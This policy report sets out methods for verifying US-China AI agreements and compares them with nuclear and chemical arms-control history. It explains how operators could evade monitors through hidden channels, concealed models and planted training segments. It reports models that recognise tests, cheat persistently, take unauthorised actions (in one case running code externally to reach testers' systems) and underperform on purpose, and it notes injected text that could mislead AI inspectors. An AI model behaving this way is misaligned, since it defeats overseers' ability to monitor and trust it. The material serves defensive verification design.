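Cankaya thinks inspectors could demand an exact match. The operator would record the type of chip, the exact weights, the software, how it divided the work among chips, and the number of requests in each batch. Other computers could then imitate the original rounding. Cankaya has demonstrated this on a model with four billion parameters, but has not yet made the program efficient.

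### How many checks are enough

Inspectors need to repeat surprisingly little of the work. If 1% of the records are false and inspectors check 300 at random, they will find at least one false record about 95% of the time:

1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

The chance of finding a false record is almost the same for a million records as for a billion. It depends much more on the share that is false. If only one record in 1,000 is false, inspectors who check 300 have a 26% chance of finding one, and they would need to check about 3,000 to get back to 95%.

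A small violation is more likely to be caught the longer it continues. Suppose an operator falsifies one answer in 100,000. Checking 300 answers a day has a 0.3% chance of catching a false one on any given day, but about a 67% chance over a year.

These calculations assume that the operator has committed to its records before the inspectors choose the sample, and that the log is complete. Random checks can't find work that was never in the log. If an operator has a second cable or a hidden radio, inspectors could check every record and find nothing wrong.

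### Work that never enters the log

The tap is mainly meant to stop the results of secret work from leaving unnoticed. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* that a tap at the edge of a cluster doesn't directly prevent the work. Guards would have to watch the building, and sensors would detect radio and sound signals. Cankaya also recommends jamming and power-line filters to keep any hidden connection below a few kilobits a second. At one kilobit a second, a one-terabyte model would take about 250 years to send, though a short set of instructions could get through in seconds.

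An operator could also leave a secret model in the machines' memory and return to it after an inspection. To prevent this, inspectors could ask for proof that the operator has erased the memory. The operator fills all of it with numbers that the inspectors can predict, and the inspectors then ask for the contents of random locations. They set a time limit too short for the machine to recalculate a missing number or fetch it from elsewhere. If the answers are correct and on time, those numbers must be in the memory, which leaves no room for a model.

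Amodo's *Memory Wipes* estimates that this would take about 43 minutes for the working memory of one tray of Nvidia's GB200 system, and could take more than 24 hours with the disks included. Doing this weekly would use about 0.4% of the tray's time without the disks and 14% with them.

The operator would have to erase everything at once, since it could otherwise move a secret file from one machine to the next. Amodo also expects that less than one gibibyte on each tray, which holds the basic software, can't be erased. That is far too little for a frontier model, but 1,000 trays with nearly a gibibyte each could hold about a terabyte in total. Inspectors would need to prevent the operator from pooling this space.

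### Repeating parts of a training run

Inspectors can check a training run much as they check answers. The operator saves snapshots of the model during training, and commits to the fingerprint of each snapshot and of the code and data used between them. Inspectors choose at random a segment between two consecutive snapshots. The guarded cluster repeats the training from the first snapshot with the declared code and data, and compares the result with the second. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a version for companies' customers, which allows for small rounding differences. Because each segment needs only its own starting snapshot, several computers can check different segments at the same time.

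Suppose a run of 10²⁶ operations is divided into 10,000 segments. Inspectors would need 3% of the original computing to repeat 300 of them, or about 870 of the 29,000 chips in the earlier example, running for the same 100 days. If the run were divided into 100,000 segments, they would need only 87 chips to repeat 300, but the snapshots would fill 100 petabytes at one terabyte each.

Checking 300 of 10,000 segments would probably expose an operator that had falsified 1% of the total, but would have only a 3% chance of finding a single false segment. One segment could be enough to plant a hidden behaviour in the model, so this kind of sampling is better at catching large amounts of secret training than at catching sabotage.

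Repeating the work also can't show that the declared data is harmless. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data that an operator has designed to fool a partial re-run as an unsolved problem. Network monitoring is also harder for training a model than for running one. A few hundred chips can run a model on their own, so a tap can cover them as one unit. For training, according to Cankaya, inspectors might have to monitor the entire cluster as one unit or use taps that can handle the enormous flow of data between chips.

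### Enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs

Two other technologies might reduce the need for a guarded cluster. The simpler is a secure enclave (or trusted execution environment), a protected area of a processor that encrypts its data and keeps out even the machine's owner. It can also sign a statement identifying the program it is running. An operator could load the tested model into an enclave and give inspectors the signed statement.

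Recent Nvidia chips have such enclaves, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers them suitable for checks on a single chip and not yet on a full training run. They also depend on several American suppliers. According to *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025), Nvidia's system works only with an enclave on the main processor, such as those from Intel and AMD. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) describes Nvidia's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. Chinese officials have suspected Nvidia's H20 chip of containing a hidden off switch, so they are unlikely to accept a signed statement from Nvidia's chips as proof.

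A zero-knowledge proof shows mathematically that a calculation had a stated result, without revealing anything about the private data used or requiring trust in the chip. Dong writes that modern cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened without giving away a model's weights or data. That is true in principle, but proving a calculation takes far more computing than doing it. One system took 803 seconds on an A100 chip to prove that a model with 13 billion parameters had processed 2,048 tokens.

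Sampling makes such proofs more affordable. Cankaya calculates that 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 could prove about 11,000 answers a day. If every proof succeeded, inspectors could be 95% confident that fewer than 0.028% of that day's answers were false:

1 − 0.99972¹¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

A model 100 times larger would need about 1,000 chips for the same assurance, if the computation required kept growing as slowly as it did in the original experiments. Two technical obstacles remain. The proofs work with whole numbers and can't yet reproduce the exact rounding of AI chips. Most of the systems also require the operator to publish the model's design, which American companies treat as a secret.

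| Method | Cost | Progress so far |
|---|---|---|
| Power monitoring | A sensor on each chip's power supply | One chip and a small model |
| Recomputation with network taps | Cankaya aims for under 10% of the price of the monitored hardware, and ideally under 1% | A pilot on one rack is under way |
| Memory erasure | Lost running time, especially if it includes disks | Early tests, with estimates for larger systems |
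| Secure enclaves | Already part of recent Nvidia chips | Single-chip tasks |
| Zero-knowledge proofs | About 13 minutes of one chip's time for each sampled answer from a mid-sized model | Research demonstrations |

### Equipment that both countries could trust

Each country would have good reason to reject inspection devices made by the other. Researchers have hidden a flaw in a chip by altering the chemistry of its silicon, without adding any parts, and this change is nearly impossible to find even with an electron microscope. Nuclear inspectors had the same problem with instruments for checking warheads. Cankaya quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system".

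Cankaya therefore proposes that neither country should have to trust the other's chips. Each would rely on its own, and they would share only parts simple enough for both to inspect. An optical splitter, for example, is little more than two glass fibres fused together, and it copies a beam of light without electronics. When an American tap in a Chinese data centre sent a fingerprint to Washington, a splitter would give the Chinese operator a copy. The operator could compute the fingerprint from its own records, compare it with the copy, and notice if the tap had sent anything extra.

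The timing of the tap's signals might still carry a hidden message. To prevent that, a Chinese device would change each signal's timing before passing it on, and another splitter would let the Americans confirm that the device had changed nothing else. The operator could also hide messages in unused parts of network traffic. Cankaya and colleagues propose overwriting those parts with random numbers that both countries had helped to generate, so that neither could choose them. They expect that a small team of engineers could develop a demonstration device in a few months.

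The guarded cluster is harder because it needs powerful chips, and China's best chips are slower than America's. Cankaya suggests that a simple Chinese-made device could supervise Nvidia chips even if the chips can't be trusted. The device would give them the inputs but not the operator's recorded answer, so a compromised chip could not copy that answer and would have to do the calculation to pass the check.

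A malicious device could still leak one bit of information each time it failed on purpose. If the two sides tolerated ten faults a month, leaking a 256-bit encryption key this way would take more than two years. They would have to agree on such a limit in advance and investigate any device that exceeded it.

### If the cryptography failed

A newly discovered weakness in cryptography could let an operator defeat some of these tools. Enclaves depend on digital signatures, so anyone who could forge a signature could fake a statement about the model in use. Fingerprints depend on hash functions. An operator that could create two files with the same fingerprint could use one and show inspectors the other, but it would have to prepare both before sending the fingerprint. Finding such a weakness later would not, by itself, let the operator replace an honest old record.

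Even a serious weakness in the cryptography would leave part of the system working, because power sensors, optical splitters and guards don't depend on it. Engineers could also replace a broken signature method. Some zero-knowledge proofs are designed to resist quantum computers, though Cankaya notes that they are larger. But either government might discover a weakness and keep it secret. Negotiators could reduce that danger by requiring two unrelated kinds of fingerprint for every record and a quick procedure for replacing an algorithm.

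### The 2026 pilots

Engineers have begun to combine these tools into working systems. Amodo is building a recomputation pilot that uses network taps and Karvonen and colleagues' method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. It has published early work on memory erasure and hosted the chip for Kimpson's power test, but its account of the pilot includes no results for the complete system.

A second project will try to defeat the checks. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes two servers, with 16 Nvidia H100 chips in total, at a government-funded research institute. Lucid, a start-up, is installing equipment to establish where the chips are, how the institute is using them and which model they have loaded. The institute's own specialists will attack the equipment, for example by faking power readings, replacing firmware or sending data along hidden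 routes. Lucid cannot review their plan in advance, and the two organisations have agreed to publish failures as well as successes. The project is due to last 18 months, and Lucid's description contains no test results.

One of the testbed's targets is to estimate computing from power use with an error of no more than 10%. That would be useful progress, but in a data centre with 100,000 chips, a 10% error would leave the work of 10,000 in doubt. Lucid Computing says the testbed is "not a treaty-grade verification stack" and that nobody has worked out how to extend it from two servers to 100,000 chips. It also cites an assessment of the whole field in which Amodo rated the security of recomputation servers and physical audits as not on track and found that adversarial testing of recomputation had not started.

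More people are now working on the problem. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) reports that over 100 researchers and engineers attended a meeting in May 2026 on how outsiders can gather evidence about AI systems without full access to them. But a successful test by a European institute would not be enough for Beijing or Washington. Each would want its own specialists to attack the equipment, and they might keep the best attacks secret.

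### Testing models that can recognise a test

Knowing which model is running is useful only if someone knows what it can do. The United States and China could test models together without exchanging secrets. Scher and Thiergart suggest an enclave that runs only programs both sides have approved. A Chinese company could supply its model, and American testers could supply confidential questions about biological weapons. Both would receive the score, but neither would see what the other supplied. The enclave could also confirm that the model had the same weights as the one in public use.

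A secure test can still give the wrong answer if the model recognises that it is being tested and behaves differently. The UN's scientific panel reported that some models do this. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) has recorded several warning signs. In one cyber test that AISI had accidentally made impossible to complete, a model tried so persistently to cheat that it ran code on an outside service in an attempt to reach the institute's test systems. AISI says its counts of such cheating are lower-bound estimates because its monitoring program may miss some cases.

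Dong cites 19 unauthorised actions that AISI reported in August 2026, all by agents using Anthropic or OpenAI models in controlled cyber tests. The actions caused no known harm. If newer models behaved better in the same tests, they might be safer, or they might only have recognised the test.

Oversight could also become harder as models improve. In May 2026, AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* drew on interviews with 25 experts to examine how well today's oversight methods would keep working and how they might deteriorate. One way to protect these methods would be to require that the reasoning a model writes before it answers stay readable, so that human supervisors can follow the model's goals and actions. Cankaya gives this as an example of a rule that the United States and China might adopt. Developers would have to avoid frontier models that reason only in a form people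 can't read.

Running more tests doesn't necessarily reveal what a model can do. Checking 300 random records in a log is powerful because a false record can't change when an inspector selects it. But a model that recognises tests can hide an ability in 300 of them, and would probably hide it in 3,000. AISI has evaluated ten methods for detecting models that deliberately underperform, and a treaty could require joint tests to include such methods.

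The records kept for recomputation also provide evidence, because they come from real use. In Cankaya's plan, an AI inspector inside the guarded cluster could read a random sample of a model's past work and report only whether it broke a rule. Inspectors could re-examine old records with better software, so a cheater would have to hide its behaviour from future methods too. The text might contain instructions designed to mislead the AI inspector. Each country would therefore want to run its own inspector on the same records and investigate any disagreement between the two.

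## How two-country deals and wider treaties have worked together

American, Soviet and later Russian officials spent decades checking each other's weapons without learning each other's secrets, often while many other states were negotiating a treaty on the same subject. Their efforts, along with a nuclear agreement in South America and a US-China climate announcement, are the best evidence on whether a deal between two rivals helps or hinders a treaty open to all countries.

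| Subject | Who agreed first | Who did the checking | What the wider treaty or body added | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | US and Soviet Union wrote most of the 1968 treaty, then limited their own missiles in 1972 | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in states without the bomb; satellites over the superpowers | Rules for nearly every other state | Treaty still in force; last US-Russian limits expired in 2026 |
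| Nuclear tests | US and Soviet Union, 1974 | Each other, from 1988 | A worldwide monitoring network | The 1996 total ban has never entered into force |
| Intermediate-range missiles | US and Soviet Union, 1987 | Each other, until 2001 | Nothing; other states did not join | Ended in 2019 |
| Chemical weapons | US and Soviet Union, 1989–90, during wider talks | Each other on trial visits, then an international inspectorate | Permanent inspectors and one ban for all | Declared stocks gone by 2023 |
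| Climate | US and China, 2014, during UN talks | No inspectors; experts review national reports | Near-universal membership | In force, but the US left again in January 2026 |
| Brazilian and Argentine nuclear material | The two countries, 1991 | A joint agency and the IAEA | A separate verdict from outside | Still working |
| Plutonium from dismantled weapons | US, Russia and the IAEA together, 1996 | Nobody | Inspectors, if the plan had gone ahead | Abandoned in 2002 |

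### The Non-Proliferation Treaty and the superpower talks

In August 1967, the United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) to a disarmament conference in Geneva. States without nuclear weapons would promise not to acquire them and accept IAEA safeguards, the accounting and inspections used to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. The nuclear powers would not have to accept inspections. Other governments objected to the imbalance and won Article VI, which commits every party to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race.

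When the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, President Lyndon Johnson announced that Washington and Moscow would hold talks on limiting their long-range missiles. The talks led to the first limits in 1972, and each side used its own satellites to check that the other complied. Article VI of the treaty did little to restrain the two arsenals at first. The number of nuclear warheads in the world rose from roughly 40,000 in 1968 to about 70,000 in 1986.

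The NPT, the wider treaty, had more influence in 1995, when its members had to decide whether to extend it. They made it permanent, and as part of the bargain the nuclear powers agreed to finish negotiating a complete ban on nuclear tests by 1996, which they did. The NPT and the superpower talks served different purposes. The IAEA had no authority over American and Soviet missiles, and a deal between Washington and Moscow could not have bound West Germany or Japan.

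### Measuring a nuclear test on the other's soil

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Each country planned to estimate the size of the other's tests from the seismic waves they caused. van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the general formula, where M is the strength of the wave, q is the explosive power in kilotons, and A and B are constants taken from past tests:

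M = A + B log q + correction for local rock

The correction mattered a great deal. Hot rock under the Nevada test site absorbs seismic waves, so an explosion there looks smaller from a distance than the same explosion in Kazakhstan. In 1965 the United States set off an 80-kiloton explosion in Alaska, and the Nevada formula put it at 300. With an error of that size, a legal Soviet test at the limit would have looked like a flagrant violation:

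150 × 300 ÷ 80 ≈ 560 kilotons

The treaty provided for an exchange of test data to determine the correction, but only after ratification. American senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted the measurements, so the two countries went for years without the data that could have settled those doubts.

The United States and the Soviet Union got round this with the Joint Verification Experiment. On 17 August 1988, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and on 14 September American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan. The American method used a cable in a hole near the bomb. The spreading shock wave crushed the cable, and the speed at which the cable shortened showed the explosion's power. According to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*, this was the first time that scientists from the two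 countries' weapons laboratories had been able to work together.

The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *TTBT Fact Sheet* (2017) credits the experiment with the treaty's ratification in December 1990. A companion treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions, signed in 1976, took effect at the same time. Van der Vink and Paine give the experiment less credit, arguing that the Reagan and Bush administrations wanted to keep testing and exaggerated the seismic uncertainty to delay a complete ban. Paine worked for an environmental group that campaigned for such a ban, but the Soviet results support the argument, since all were within the scatter expected from legal tests.

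The Soviet Union carried out its last test seven weeks before the treaty was ratified, so American inspectors never measured a Soviet explosion under it, despite the 16-year wait. The experiment removed a technical excuse for delay, but it could not make either government want a stricter limit.

India blocked the treaty banning all nuclear tests at the Geneva conference in 1996. Australia then took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3. The treaty can't enter into force until 44 named states ratify it, and the United States and China have only signed it. Its monitoring stations have nevertheless detected North Korea's nuclear tests, and they give smaller countries evidence that once came mainly from the superpowers.

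### Missile inspectors and the countries outside the treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 missiles while each other's inspectors watched. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah, to check what left each factory.

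Some of the missiles were in other countries, including West Germany, Italy and Czechoslovakia. Those governments didn't join the treaty, but they signed separate agreements to let the inspectors in. An AI agreement could use the same arrangement for American or Chinese computing in third countries.

Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a missile that the treaty banned. Russia denied it, and neither side still had the right to inspect. In January 2019 Russia displayed the missile's launch tube. American officials did not attend, saying that a static display could not show the missile's range. The treaty ended that August.

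Many Americans also wanted to leave the treaty because of China. An American admiral told Congress in 2017 that about 95% of the missiles in China's land-based force would have violated the treaty if China had belonged to it. Washington and Moscow had anticipated the problem and appealed at the UN General Assembly in 2007 for other countries to join, but they had nothing to offer China in return for giving up most of its missiles. The case suggests that a two-country limit can become harder to keep as other countries catch up, and that inviting them to join 20 years later may be too late.

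### Chemical weapons and climate

Governments had been negotiating a chemical weapons ban in Geneva for years when the United States and the Soviet Union, which had by far the largest stocks, agreed in September 1989 to exchange data on their stocks and visit each other's sites. In June 1990 the two countries agreed to stop production and cut their stocks to 5,000 tonnes each.

The 1990 agreement never entered into force, but its failure did little harm because a wider treaty replaced it. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, banned the weapons for all its members and created an international inspectorate in The Hague. The treaty allowed the inspectorate to rely partly on American and Russian inspections, but those never began under the 1990 agreement, so it did the work itself. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017 and the United States in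 2023. Many governments doubt that Russia had declared everything, because Britain accused it of using a nerve agent in Salisbury in 2018.

Climate is the only one of these cases that began with a joint step by the United States and China. In November 2014, Barack Obama announced that American emissions would fall by 26–28% from their 2005 level by 2025, and Xi Jinping said that Chinese carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. The two countries also agreed that duties should reflect "different national circumstances", and negotiators used that wording in the Paris Agreement a year later. Both countries joined the agreement on the same day in September 2016. It could enter into force only after countries producing 55% of world emissions had joined, and these two produced about 38%.

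The announcement helped because many governments had refused to act until the two largest emitters did. But it is a weak precedent for verification, because under the Paris Agreement each country sets its own target, reports its own emissions and faces no penalty for missing the target. The United States has left twice. The agreement remained in force both times, but it had no means of keeping American policy in place.

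### Rivals who inspect each other

In the 1970s, Brazil and Argentina had military governments and refused to join the NPT, and outsiders suspected that their nuclear programmes were meant to produce a bomb. *“A verification cotton” between crystals* (2025), a history of their later agreement, recounts that in 1974 Brazil's president, Ernesto Geisel, ruled out nuclear cooperation until the two countries had settled their disputes, including one over a dam on the Paraná River. When an American congressman proposed mutual inspections in 1977, Brazilian officials dismissed the idea.

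The rivalry then eased for other reasons. Argentina and Brazil settled the dam dispute in 1979, Brazil quietly helped Argentina during its 1982 war with Britain, and civilians replaced both military governments. In 1987 and 1988, each president visited an enrichment plant that the other country had built in secret.

Argentina and Brazil first planned for each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's facilities. Officials then realised that if Brazilian inspectors found something odd at an Argentine plant, the two governments would be in direct conflict. In 1991 the two countries created a joint body, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), to act as a buffer between them.

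Argentina and Brazil each report their stocks of nuclear material, and every change in them, to ABACC. The agency then sends inspectors from each country to the other's sites. Suppose a Brazilian plant reports that it received 1,000 kilograms of uranium and shipped 900, and an Argentine inspector finds 97 kilograms left. The missing three kilograms could be due to a measuring error, material stuck in the pipes or theft. ABACC compares the difference with the known accuracy of the instruments and asks the plant to explain. If the explanation isn't good enough, the agency can order a special inspection.

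*ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022) reports that the agency's inspectors have regular jobs in the Brazilian and Argentine nuclear industries and work for ABACC only during missions. They know the technology well, but they also have careers at home to protect, which is one reason to have an independent check on their findings. The agency's budget was about $5 million a year, split equally between the two countries. ABACC lists 75 facilities, 98 inspectors and 119 inspections for 2025, so at that budget the system costs roughly $67,000 per facility a year.

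The IAEA checks Brazil and Argentina alongside their joint agency. Under an agreement between the two countries and the two agencies, in force since March 1994, the agencies coordinate their visits but must draw independent conclusions, according to the American non-profit NTI. The IAEA takes its own measurements and would refer a violation to the UN Security Council. This protects other countries if Brazil and Argentina cheat together, which the joint agency could not rule out by itself. American and European observers had feared such cheating in the 1980s.

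It took ABACC about three years to convince the IAEA that it could do serious technical work. Disputes over secrets also continued. In 2004 Brazil hid its centrifuges at Resende behind panels, saying it was protecting its technology, and Brazil and the IAEA took months to agree on how much inspectors could see. But the arrangement has lasted, and the four parties met again in Rio de Janeiro in November 2026. It also brought both countries into the wider treaty, the NPT, which they had called discriminatory. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998.

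Two of the agency's directors told Dunlap that it had depended on compatible technical systems, political and military confidence, and a willingness to accept strict inspections. The United States and China have little political or military confidence in each other and have shown little willingness to accept strict inspections. Brazil and Argentina also had no bombs to hide, and both wanted outsiders to believe them.

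### A green light instead of a measurement

By the mid-1990s, the United States and Russia both had tonnes of plutonium left over from the Cold War, and they wanted to show that it would not go back into weapons. In 1996 they and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative to work out how the agency could monitor the plutonium. But normal IAEA measurements would have revealed secrets of bomb design, and the NPT forbids nuclear powers to help other states build the bomb.

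The three parties considered four levels of checking, from accepting only material with no secret properties to following warheads from when workers took them off their missiles. Shea, who formerly headed the initiative at the IAEA, explains in *The Trilateral Initiative* that they chose the second level. Inspectors would confirm that a container held weapons-grade plutonium but would not try to prove that it came from a warhead.

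They designed an information barrier, which lets a machine make a secret measurement and shows the inspector only whether the result passes. Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe the parts. A check would go like this:

1. The host country puts a closed container into a shielded chamber.
2. One detector records gamma rays. Their energies show whether plutonium is present and how much of it is plutonium-240, which is scarce in weapons material, compared with plutonium-239.
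3. Another detector counts neutrons. Plutonium-240 atoms split on their own and release several neutrons at once, so the number of these bursts shows how much plutonium-240 there is.
4. A simple computer inside the barrier works out the total mass and compares the results with limits that the parties have agreed.
5. The inspector sees a green light for yes or a red light for no on each of three questions: whether there is plutonium, whether it is weapons-grade, and whether there is more than the agreed minimum.

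Suppose the neutrons indicate 0.24 kilograms of plutonium-240, and the gamma rays show that it makes up 6% of the plutonium, with the rest plutonium-239. The computer calculates:

mass = 0.24 ÷ 0.06 = 4 kilograms

ratio = 6 ÷ 94 ≈ 0.064

To count as weapons-grade, the plutonium must have a ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1. If the minimum mass is set at two kilograms, a container of weapons-grade plutonium turns all three lights green whether it holds 2.1 kilograms or much more, so the inspector can't tell how much plutonium a bomb needs. The minimum must stay fixed, because an inspector who could keep changing it would soon find the exact mass.

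The computers had no hard drives, and their working memory was erased when they lost power. A separate device cut the power if anyone opened the cabinet during a secret measurement. Shielding blocked radio signals, and one-way connections let only the answers out.

Inspectors also had to know that they could trust the green light. They could test the machine in an open mode, using plutonium with no secret properties, and read all the data. The detectors received no signal indicating the mode, so they could not be rigged to work correctly only during tests. AI evaluators would like the same assurance, but some models can recognise a test from its content.

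Secrecy made faults harder to repair. The first two American prototypes had intermittent problems that appeared only in the secure mode, where engineers couldn't see the diagnostic data. A bigger problem was deciding who should build the machine. A machine built by the host might show green whatever was inside, and one built by the IAEA might record secrets. The favoured solution was for the host to build several identical copies and let the IAEA take some away to examine. If the host had rigged two of ten copies and the IAEA took five apart, it would have a 78% chance of finding at least one:

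1 − (5 × 4) ÷ (10 × 9) ≈ 78%

### Why nobody used the information barrier

By November 2001, according to Shea, Russia and the United States were close to agreeing on a model contract with the IAEA. Less than a year later they ended the initiative. In a later conference summary, Shea wrote that the two countries' new administrations decided to "call it a success, and walk away". George W. Bush's administration did not support the disarmament programme that NPT members had adopted in 2000, which endorsed the initiative, and Vladimir Putin's government was less interested than its predecessor. A separate US-Russian agreement on disposing of plutonium had also drawn attention away from the initiative.

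There were also practical disputes. The Americans wanted to submit whole bomb cores, while the Russians planned to melt theirs into two-kilogram balls first. The parties had not settled who would pay or when the IAEA could stop monitoring material. Shea himself said at a 2014 seminar that nobody had solved the problem of trusting the equipment, according to VCDNP's *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative* (2014). The initiative's final report was therefore somewhat too optimistic in finding no technical obstacle to verification.

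American and Russian laboratories kept making progress after the politicians had stopped. They finished a prototype and demonstrated it in 2009 to the satisfaction of Russian security officials, though the IAEA would still have had to approve it. This history fits a problem Mayhew (2021) describes in *Verification Is Possible*, that governments won't pay for verification research until they want an agreement, and may no longer want one by the time the research is ready.

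The project was easy to abandon because it was a feasibility study with no target for how much plutonium either country would submit. Neither country broke a promise by stopping, and the IAEA, though a full partner, had no commitment to hold them to. A joint US-China research programme on AI verification could end the same way if the governments never said what they would do with the results.

### New START and China's refusal

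New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons. It capped deployed warheads at 1,550 on each side and allowed each country up to 18 inspections a year. The pandemic stopped the inspections in 2020, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, during its war in Ukraine. In autumn 2025, Putin offered to keep the treaty's main limits for a year after it expired. The National Institute for Public Policy (2025) called the offer a "cynical ploy" because Russia had already stopped on-site verification. The treaty expired in February 2026.

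The day after New START expired, Secretary of State Marco Rubio called its expiry the end of an outdated bilateral model, according to the Center for Global Security Research's *Annotated Bibliography* (2026). New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* argues more harshly that Moscow disregards some of its commitments whenever relations are hostile, which is when they matter most. Fella, Mayhew and Selezneva (2025), in *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control*, see the present crisis as following five decades of largely successful cooperation. These last two views are compatible, because the inspections gave both sides good information for years but could not keep a government in a treaty it no longer valued.

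The United States has long wanted China included in any new nuclear arms agreement. In 2020 a Chinese official replied that China would gladly join talks if the United States first reduced its arsenal to China's level. In early 2025, the United States had about 3,700 warheads in its military stockpile and China had about 600. An equal limit at the American level would let China expand its stockpile about sixfold, while one at the Chinese level would require the United States to scrap about five-sixths of its own. China broke off arms control talks with the United States in July 2024 over American arms sales to Taiwan.

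China has been more willing to accept rules that apply to many countries. It joined the NPT in 1992 and the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and it has admitted international inspectors under both. The chemical ban is the more telling case because it set the same limit of zero for every country and so did not preserve an American lead. The NPT, by contrast, favoured China as one of the five recognised nuclear powers. China's record suggests that it objects less to inspectors in general than to unequal limits and American inspectors.

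### Where AI differs

Governments owned the bombs, missiles and test sites in most of these cases, but private companies build frontier models. The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent, because its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants as well as military ones. Chemical companies took part in trial inspections before the treaty was finished, which helped negotiators write rules the industry could accept. AI companies could also take part in trial inspections, although a file of model weights is easier to steal than a chemical plant's secrets.

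AI also changes much faster than weapons did. A 150-kiloton limit meant the same thing in 1990 as in 1974. Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. A limit drafted at the start of a six-year effort like the Trilateral Initiative would then be about 700 times too loose by the end:

3⁶ = 729

Plutonium is scarce and hard to make, and it gives off radiation that identifies it. Nothing in AI has all three properties. Advanced chips come closest, but they have many legal uses and give off no signal as distinctive. An inspector could seal a container holding four kilograms of plutonium and know that the material was no longer available for a bomb, but sealing one copy of a model's weights would not stop anyone from using the other copies.

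The United States and China also have no history of inspecting each other's weapons. The closest they have come is probably in finance. In 2022, after the United States threatened to expel Chinese companies from its stock exchanges, China let American regulators inspect those companies' auditors in Hong Kong, though not on the mainland. This shows that Beijing can accept American inspectors when the consequences of refusal are serious enough, but these inspectors examined only accounts.

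### What the cases show about sequence

Two-country deals and wider treaties have worked in different orders. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the NPT before they limited their own weapons. Brazil and Argentina first made a deal with each other and joined the wider treaty later. On chemical weapons and climate, the wider talks were already under way when the two leading countries in each case helped move them forward. These cases don't suggest that a bilateral deal has to wait for a multilateral one or that it usually undercuts one.

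The evidence that bilateral deals cause wider ones to succeed is weaker than the number of cases suggests. The joint nuclear experiment, the missile treaty and the chemical agreements all date from 1987 to 1990, when Mikhail Gorbachev was changing Soviet policy on many subjects, so they are closer to one success than to three independent ones. US-China relations in 2026 don't resemble the US-Soviet thaw of those years.

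ABACC is well known partly because it survived, while a similar attempt by North and South Korea in the same period failed. In a joint declaration that took effect in February 1992, the two Koreas renounced nuclear weapons and promised to inspect each other through a joint commission. The commission never agreed on how the inspections would work, so none took place, and North Korea tested a bomb in 2006. IAEA inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's accounts in 1992, which shows that an outside body can help when a bilateral system fails, but they could not stop the programme.

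The cases support starting the technical work early. It took more than a decade to develop a convincing prototype of the information barrier, and 16 years to agree on checks for the treaty to limit nuclear tests. Baker and colleagues note that the Cuban Missile Crisis and the attacks of 11 September 2001 each led to quick international cooperation, and suggest that an AI disaster could do the same. If so, the two governments would have to use whatever tools already existed.

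The history of arms control also supports bringing in other countries before the original two lose interest. When the 1990 chemical agreement failed, an international inspectorate took over its work within a few years. When the missile treaty and New START ended, nothing replaced them. American and Chinese negotiators could design checks that other countries could later adopt, and set limits that don't depend on who is ahead today. Such an agreement would take longer to negotiate than a private bargain between two leaders. China's refusal to join the nuclear limits suggests that these limits would be harder to agree on than the checks.

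## How a UN body could host a two-country arrangement, and what would hold it in place

The United States and China could negotiate AI limits with each other and still give the United Nations part of the work. Its role could range from filing a treaty's text to sending inspectors into data centres. Because the US government opposes giving international bodies control over AI, a UN body would probably have to start with a small role.

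### Four degrees of UN involvement

| | Registration | Endorsement | Technical services | Inspecting agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal act | A binding agreement, filed with the UN Secretariat | A resolution | A contract between both governments and a UN body | A treaty that creates the agency, and an agreement linking it to the UN |
| Who votes | Nobody | General Assembly, or Security Council | The UN body's own members | The United States and China, by consensus |
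| Who pays | The UN's regular budget | The UN's regular budget | The two governments | The two governments |
| Secrets the UN side sees | None | None | Sealed files that it can't open | Training code, data and copies of models |
| How either country could block it | Sign nothing binding | Veto in the Council; no veto in the Assembly | End the contract | Veto an inspection or refuse entry |
| Origin of the design | UN Charter | UN Charter | Illustration | MIRI's published draft, with a UN link added as an illustration |

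Article 102 of the United Nations Charter already requires members to register every treaty and international agreement with the Secretariat, which publishes it. Once an agreement is in force, either party can register it without the other's consent. Registering the September 2026 statements on AI would not make them binding. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretariat*, registration does not turn a document into a treaty if it was not one before.

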